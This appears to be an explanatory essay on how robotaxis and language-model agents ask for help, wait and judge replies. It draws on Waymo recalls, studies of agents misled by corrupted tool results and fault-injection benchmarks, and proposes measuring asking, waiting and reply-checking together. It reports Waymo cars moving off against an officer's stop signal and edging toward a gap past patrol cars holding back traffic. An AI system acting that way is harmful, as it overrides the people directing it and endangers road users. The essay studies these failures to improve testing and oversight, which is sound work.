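Valid guidance from the right person can stop applying, or seem to. In November 2026, Waymo filed a recall over intersections where a person directs traffic, on the same day as its recall over closed freeway lanes. According to Claims Journal, the intersection recall followed a collision in which a Waymo car obeyed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily obstructed the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars on November 6, before filing.

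The public accounts don't say exactly what the officer signaled. Rivers writes that cars "failed to stay stopped for police hand signals", which suggests the officer had told the car to wait and it moved off when it could no longer see the signal. If so, the car treated the instruction as canceled because the officer was out of sight.

Waymo had reported a similar crash to NHTSA (2026) in May. Police officers were directing traffic at an intersection in Austin when a Waymo car stopped, waited for cross traffic to clear and drove in. Another driver, whom an officer had directed to enter, collided with the Waymo car as it slowed to yield. Waymo reported no injuries. The crash report mentions neither an obstructed officer nor any signal to the Waymo car, so this may not be the collision behind the recall, but it shows why a gap in traffic can't replace an officer's permission.

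To balance caution and obedience, a car should probably treat some instructions as lasting longer than others. An officer's "stop" should last until someone cancels it, even if a truck hides the officer for ten seconds. If the officer doesn't reappear, the car can ask a remote helper. "Go" should lapse quickly, like a helper's answer about a bus. A car that loses sight of the officer before entering the intersection should wait for a new signal. One already halfway across should usually finish crossing, since stopping there would be more dangerous.

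The safeguards for software agents follow the same pattern, since they preserve instructions to wait but let approvals expire.

Mack Hogan points out in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that the person waving a car through a red light may not be a police officer. The car could stop for anyone who holds up a hand, since an unnecessary stop usually does little harm, but pass a red light only for someone it can identify as an officer or traffic worker. Pranksters could then delay cars, so a car stopped for a long time would still need a helper.

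### Language-model agents and bad information

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blindly Trust It*, tested what happens when an agent receives unreliable information during a task. The bad information came from tools, mainly a search tool, and not from people. Their agents could search a small collection of encyclopedia pages, look things up in them and give an answer, in at most eight steps. The researchers kept the instructions and tools the same and changed only what the tools returned:

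- In the clean condition, the search tool returned what the agent had asked for.
- In the no-feedback condition, it returned no evidence, so the agent had to rely on what it already knew.
- In the shuffled condition, it returned paragraphs from the wrong pages.

The no-feedback condition can show whether bad information is worse for the agent than none, not just whether it is worse than good information. The table shows results on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several pages, and FEVER, where the agent judges whether a claim is true. HotpotQA scores measure how closely the words of an answer match the correct one, out of 100. FEVER scores are the percentage correct.

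| Test and model | Clean | No feedback | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA: Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| HotpotQA: Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| HotpotQA: GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| FEVER: Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| FEVER: Llama-3.1-8B | 68.2 | 42.5 | 3.1 |

Every model did worse with misleading information than with none. GPT-4o could answer about half of the HotpotQA questions from memory, but almost none after searches that returned the wrong pages. Wrong calculator results had the same effect. Qwen2.5-7B solved 83% of a set of math problems with a working calculator, 52% with no calculator result, and 14% with results that were off by about 10%.

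An agent can score low without believing the bad information. GPT-4o used an average of 7.8 of its eight steps in the shuffled condition, so it may often have kept searching until it ran out of steps. The remedy in that case is to stop asking a source that keeps failing.

Another condition is closer to a helper who makes an occasional mistake. The first search returned a wrong but related page, and later searches worked normally. Qwen2.5-7B scored 39.1, compared with its clean score of 44.8 and 9.5 when every search returned wrong but related pages. One wrong answer did limited damage as long as the agent could find better evidence afterward. These agents only answered questions, though, and an agent that has already deleted a file or driven past a bus can't repair the mistake by reading another page.

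Warning the agents that their tools might be unreliable raised HotpotQA scores by only 1 to 6 points, depending on the model and on how much of the information was bad. For Qwen2.5-7B, more expressions of doubt in the first step were associated with more failures, so a developer can't take "I'm not certain, but" as a sign that the model will check anything.

Zhang and colleagues also tried an automatic check. The system ran each search twice and passed on the result only if the two versions shared at least half of their words. Otherwise, it told the agent there were no results. In the tests with Qwen2.5-7B, the check never let a corrupted result through. With 70% of the information corrupted, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's score by 5.9 points but lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by 4.8.

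The likely reason is that Qwen2.5-7B could answer some of the questions without feedback, while Llama-3.1-8B could answer hardly any. The check raised success by 50 percentage points on the 60 of Qwen2.5-7B's questions that it could answer without feedback, and lowered it by 5 points on the other 240, though that loss may be due to chance. Rejecting a bad answer helps only if the agent has a better alternative. A stopped car usually has one, because it can stay where it is. A software agent that rejects an answer and then guesses may be no better off, so it should leave the action undone and ask again.

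All these models date from 2024, and current agents may resist bad information much better. Agents may also respond differently to people's mistakes than to bad search results. Developers train models to follow their users' instructions, which could make a user's false statement harder to resist. But an agent can ask a person to explain an answer, which it can't do with a search tool.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

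We can measure how well an agent judges guidance by the share of wrong answers it accepts and the share of right answers it rejects. An agent can easily lower either share alone, the first by rejecting all guidance and the second by accepting all of it.

Suppose helpers give 1,000 answers and 30 are wrong. Accepting a wrong answer does 100 or 2 units of harm, depending on the task. Rejecting any answer causes a delay, which counts as 1 unit of harm. For simplicity, the table counts the delay only when the rejected answer was right.

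| Agent | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | Total cost if a mistake costs 100 | Total cost if a mistake costs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys everything | 30 of 30 | 0 of 970 | 3,000 | 60 |
| Questions some answers | 6 of 30 | 97 of 970 | 697 | 109 |
| Rejects everything | 0 of 30 | 970 of 970 | 970 | 970 |

The agent that questions some answers does best when mistakes are serious, even though 97 of the 121 answers it rejects are right. When mistakes are minor, it should obey. A company's statement that its vehicles can reject bad advice is therefore of little use unless we also know how often they reject bad and good advice, and how serious each kind of mistake is.

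Evaluating the automatic check on search results requires counting both the corrupted results it accepts and the good results it rejects. It accepted no corrupted results, but with 70% of the information corrupted, it also rejected most of the good ones. It passed on only 106 of 1,279 results, or 8%, although about 30% of single searches should have returned good information.

Road incidents are harder to classify. On November 6, 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were holding back freeway traffic to clear debris. In *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well*, Potter describes a Waymo car that edged toward a gap beside the patrol cars until the officers closed it. The car may have rejected valid guidance, or it may not have recognized the patrol cars as giving an instruction at all, in which case better judgment about when to obey would not fix the problem.

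Developers should also report the two rates separately for advice that permits an action and advice against one. The car that was 99.5% sure the road was clear was right to stop when a helper told it to, even though such warnings will be wrong 86% of the time. A single count of "wrong answers accepted" would treat most of those stops as failures, and training an agent to reduce that count would teach it to ignore warnings.

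## How can the three failures be measured together?

Most tests of agents measure one failure at a time. HiL-Bench, for example, tests whether an agent asks, but not how it waits or whether it catches a wrong answer. An agent could do well on separate tests of asking, waiting and judging answers, and still mishandle many requests that require all three. A change that reduces one failure can also make the others more common.

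### A simple model

Take only the cases in which an agent really needs help. For such a case to end well, the agent has to ask, wait safely and then take the right final action:

chance of a good ending = A × W × R

where

- A is the chance that the agent asks
- W is the chance that it waits safely, once it has asked
- R is the chance that its final action is right, once it has asked and waited safely.

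The formula is exact even if the failures are related, because W and R cover only the cases that passed the earlier steps. If A is 0.90, W is 0.95 and R is 0.97, the result is about 0.83, so about one in six needed escalations goes wrong even though all three figures look good.

The final action can be right because the helper was right, because the agent caught the helper's mistake, or because the problem went away while the agent waited, for example when the road clears in front of a stopped car.

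The model counts lucky guesses as failures. If the bakery's agent guesses a missing address and the cake arrives, the agent still didn't ask and will probably guess again next time. A company should also record how the guesses turn out, since the outcomes affect its losses.

### Why asking more can make things worse

Suppose the developer makes the agent ask more readily, and A rises to 0.99. The helpers now have longer queues and hurry their answers, so W falls to 0.85 and R to 0.93. The chance of a good ending drops to about 0.78. The table shows what happens to 1,000 cases that need help.

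| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Agent never asks | 100 | 10 |
| Harm during the wait | 45 | 148 |
| Wrong final action | 26 | 59 |
| Good ending | 829 | 783 |

An agent that asks more readily also asks when it has no need to, so the 90 extra requests are only part of the added load on human helpers. Suppose these 1,000 cases are part of 10,000 tasks, and the agent now asks needlessly in 20% of the other 9,000 instead of 2%. Total requests then rise from 1,080 to 2,790, and waits in a busy queue grow much faster than the number of requests.

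W and R could fall even without a queue. The agent used to miss the problem in the 90 extra cases, so it may understand them poorly and ask vague questions.

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *HAS-Bench*, found that extra help can also do both good and harm. They had GPT-4.1, by then an old model, work on 145 coding and research tasks with a simulated person. When the person volunteered information at a fixed point, 27 tasks that had failed succeeded, but 13 that had succeeded failed. Coding accounted for 19 of the gains and 6 of the losses, and research for the other 8 gains and 7 losses. Each task ran only once per setting, so some of these reversals may be due to chance.

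The model treats every failure as equally bad, so a change can lower the chance of a good ending and still reduce harm. Suppose that failing to ask and taking a wrong final action each cost the bakery $100 on average, but an unsafe wait costs only $10 for an idle courier. The failures in the table then cost $13,050 before the change and $8,380 after it, so the bakery should want the agent to ask more. If an unsafe wait also costs $100, the change raises the cost from $17,100 to $21,700.

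A company should therefore publish A, W and R separately, not only their product, and report the typical harm of each failure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for the nonprofit MLCommons, similarly keeps every measure separate. An agent that does not meet a safety minimum fails its assessment, however good the agent's average is.

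### A test with faults at every stage

Fault injection means deliberately introducing errors to see how a system handles them. A fault-injection test that covers a whole escalation has to hide information the agent needs, delay or drop the reply, and return wrong or outdated replies. A tester can build seven versions of this test from one bakery order.

| What happens | What a good agent does |
|---|---|
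| The address is on the order | Books the courier without asking |
| The address is missing, and the owner sends it at once | Asks, then books |
| The owner sends it three hours later | Leaves the courier unbooked and the cake in the refrigerator until then |
| The owner never replies | Leaves the courier unbooked and tries a second contact |
| The owner at once sends a street outside the postcode | Questions the street before booking |
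| The owner sends that street three hours later | Waits safely, then questions the street |
| The owner's answer is right when she sends it, but the customer then changes the address on the order | Checks the order again and uses the new address |

The version with a late, wrong reply shows whether one problem makes the other worse. If the two problems are unrelated, an agent that copes with 95% of late replies and 97% of wrong ones should cope with about 92% of replies that are both. If it copes with only 70%, something about the wait is making the agent worse at checking the reply. For example, the agent's software may have summarized the conversation and dropped the postcode.

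A wrong reply tests the agent's judgment only if the agent could have discovered the mistake. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes a fault only after showing that an agent could use its ordinary tools to find evidence against it before relying on it. A wrong street in the right postcode would fail this requirement. A full test should still include some such mistakes, because they happen and lower R, but it should report them as the helper's errors.

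### What to record

Hsu and colleagues list what to measure when an agent hands a task to a person: whether it did so at the right moment, how long the person took to respond and then to take competent control, what information reached them, whether the agent's work survived the transfer, and what the agent did during the delay. For a test of all three failures, the log also needs:

- the true answer, and the reply the agent received
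- the time at which the reply was accurate, as well as the time it arrived
- the evidence the agent had seen before it acted on the reply
- the number of other requests waiting at that moment
- the final state of the files, bookings or vehicle.

The order of events matters because similar failures can need different remedies. In one of He and colleagues' tests, an airline's booking tool reported that it had changed a flight when it hadn't. Agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. Of those 101, they had already seen the unchanged booking in 17, saw it too late in 27, and never looked in 57. Better judgment might have helped in the 17 runs, but in the other 84 the agent needed to check the booking before relying on the report.

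A developer also can't leave the scoring to a language model that reads the transcript. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared such a judge with a fuller system that also used the outside services' logs and a snapshot of the files after each run. The judge missed 44% of the safety violations that the fuller system found.

### Control cases and busy helpers

A test in which every task needs help, like HiL-Bench, would reward an agent for asking every time. The test should therefore include control tasks that need no help, which should look like the others and be about as common as they are in real work. These tasks are used to measure the precision part of a score such as Ask-F1 and show how many needless requests the helpers would receive.

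The later stages need controls too. Giving the agent a correct, prompt reply tests whether it questions good answers. VALU3S's *Test Cases* for remotely driven cars offer a pattern for testing delays. The car should remain drivable if commands take less than 150 milliseconds to arrive, and make a safety stop at 150 milliseconds. Testing on both sides of the limit shows whether the car stops too readily or too late.

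The developer can vary the load by letting more agents share each helper or by making the helper available less often. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models a helper who is available in each period with a fixed probability and can then answer one question. If that probability is one half, the average wait is two periods for a lone question and eight for the last of four questions asked at once. The developer should run the same test cases at quiet, normal and very busy times, since an agent's W may be excellent when every reply takes a minute and poor when it takes an hour.

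### What existing tests cover

Fault injection for driverless cars is older than today's language-model agents. Jha, Banerjee and colleagues (2019) put faults into a simulated car's sensors, neural networks and computing hardware in *AVFI*, then measured how many trips it completed and how many violations it committed per kilometer. They tested the car alone, without a helper.

Later vehicle studies disturbed the connection between the car and its remote driver. Malik, Aramrattana and colleagues (2023), in *Simulation-based Evaluation of a Remotely Operated Road Vehicle under Transmission Delays*, tested two safety functions that slow or stop a remotely driven car when its connection fails. The functions worked in the vast majority of simulated failures but acted too early or too late in a few. Trivedi and Warg (2023), in *Evaluating the Safety Impact of Network Disturbances for Remote Driving*,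 had people drive in a simulator over a disturbed connection. Crashes occurred with a 50-millisecond delay and 5% packet loss. These studies mostly bear on W, and only for remote driving, not remote assistance.

Tests of language-model agents cover more kinds of fault, but most of the faults come from tools and not from people.

| Study | Missing or unclear information | Late or missing replies | Wrong or outdated information |
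|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCheck | No | Tool timeouts | Yes |
| SSCBench | No | No | Yes |
| Claw-Eval | Yes | Failed tool calls | Outdated records |
| Gaia2 | Yes | Unanswered messages and failed tool calls | No |

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) records an agent's run with working tools, then repeats it with one tool response changed, so the developer can see the fault's effect. The developer can then add a remedy and run the same fault again. For the weakest of five agents, retrying a failed call raised success after a timeout from 3 cases in 10 to all 10. With outdated data, the same agent succeeded in 3 or 4 cases in 10 whatever the remedy. A fix for missing replies may therefore do nothing about bad ones. AgentCheck injects one fault at a time, so it can't show whether a delay makes a wrong answer harder to catch.

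A stronger model may not help either. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026) tested two models, and the larger one did not keep a larger share of its normal score than the smaller one when tools failed. The study found some evidence that the software around the model matters more, but two models are too few to settle the question.

Claw-Eval comes closer to a combined test, because one suite contains ambiguous requests, outdated records and tools designed to fail. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests the problems more separately. One set of tasks tests whether an agent asks about an unclear request. Another includes tasks with deadlines, such as ordering a cab if colleagues haven't replied within three minutes, and a third adds random tool failures. The simulated clock keeps running while the agent thinks, so a slow agent can miss a deadline.

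Froger and colleagues considered tasks that combined three or more abilities but decided against them, because their early attempts were unnatural and did not clearly show what had gone wrong. The objection is fair, but a request for help already has a natural order, and a log of each stage shows where the request failed. None of these studies injects faults at all three stages of a single request to a person.

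### How many trials are enough?

The limit on measuring helpers' errors also applies to agents. An agent that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of completing 300 independent trials without a failure, so a perfect result rules out only failure rates above about 1% at 95% confidence. Ruling out rates above 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, which is feasible in a simulator but rarely with people.

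The later stages get fewer trials than the first. With A at 0.90 and W at 0.95, about 351 runs produce 300 final actions to judge. If the agent asks in only 30% of the cases where it should, producing 300 final actions takes more than 1,050 runs. A developer can save time by starting some runs just after a request, but each request should be one the agent itself would make.

Comparing two versions of an agent also takes many trials. The fall from 0.83 to 0.78 in the earlier example is large enough to matter, but a test would need about 1,100 cases per version to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual significance level. Giving both versions the same cases and faults usually reduces that number. *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026) compares recovery methods this way, at several fault rates. The rates apply to each step,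 so longer tasks tend to have more faults. At a rate of 10%, a five-step task has a 41% chance of at least one fault.

Repeating the same task also shows how consistent an agent is. Ye and colleagues ran every task three times. When they injected errors, the share of tasks that a model passed at least once stayed fairly steady, but the share it passed all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. A developer who runs each task once could miss this drop. However, ten runs of 30 tasks are not 300 independent trials, because an agent that misunderstands a task may fail it every time.

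### Simulated helpers are too easy

A test of this size needs simulated helpers, but Ask2Decide showed that they tend to be more forthcoming than people. They also don't get tired or hurry when the queue is long. If their accuracy never changes, a heavy load of questions would increase waiting times but not wrong answers, so the test would understate the harm from asking too often.

To make the simulation realistic, a developer has to know where people go wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* reports how people checked an agent's code that had a hidden defect. In the first round, 33 of 36 participants checked further, but only 18 used a check that suited the task. One program, for example, kept a running total of a member's charges and refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily have exposed its defect, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the balance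 should then be zero. A simulated helper should make irrelevant checks such as that rerun about as often as people do.

The best compromise is probably to run a few hundred cases with real helpers at different workloads, adjust the simulated helper to match their behavior, and then use the simulation for the thousands of runs needed to measure rare failures. The developer would have to repeat the cases with real helpers whenever the helpers' screens, training or typical questions change.

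### What outsiders would need to see

A regulator or researcher who wanted to estimate A, W and R from real operations would need:

- the number of requests per mile or per task, and the number of times the agent should have asked but didn't
- how long each wait lasted, and where the vehicle stood or what the software had left unfinished
- how often helpers were wrong, and how often the agent followed wrong answers and rejected right ones.

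How often the agent fails to ask for help when it should is the hardest to measure, because there is no request to count. A company could estimate it by reviewing a random sample of situations in which the agent acted alone. If the agent needed help in 1% of them, a sample of 300 would contain about three such cases.

The total number of requests is also essential, because ten harmful answers a year would be an excellent record for a company that handles a million requests and a poor one for a company that handles a thousand. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, the seven companies that refused to tell him how often their helpers step in assured him that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office cites the Austin school bus as a reason to doubt that assurance.

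Existing reporting rules cover only part of this. The federal crash-reporting order covers certain crashes, so a wrong answer that doesn't lead to a crash, as in Austin, can go unreported. California's form for immobilized vehicles is more useful for estimating W because it includes the place and length of each stop. Neither includes the total number of requests or the share of answers that were wrong, and the senator's office found no federal standards for remote assistance.

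Outsiders know even less about software agents. Hsu and colleagues point out that US bank regulators excluded AI agents from their guidance on model risk in April 2026, and that there is no published standard for describing what a bank's agent may do. Under their proposal, a bank would state an agent's limits and then test them, and an independent assessor would repeat the tests for riskier agents. The tests would include the handoff measures. The proposal is a voluntary draft, and a bank that adopted it might not publish the results.
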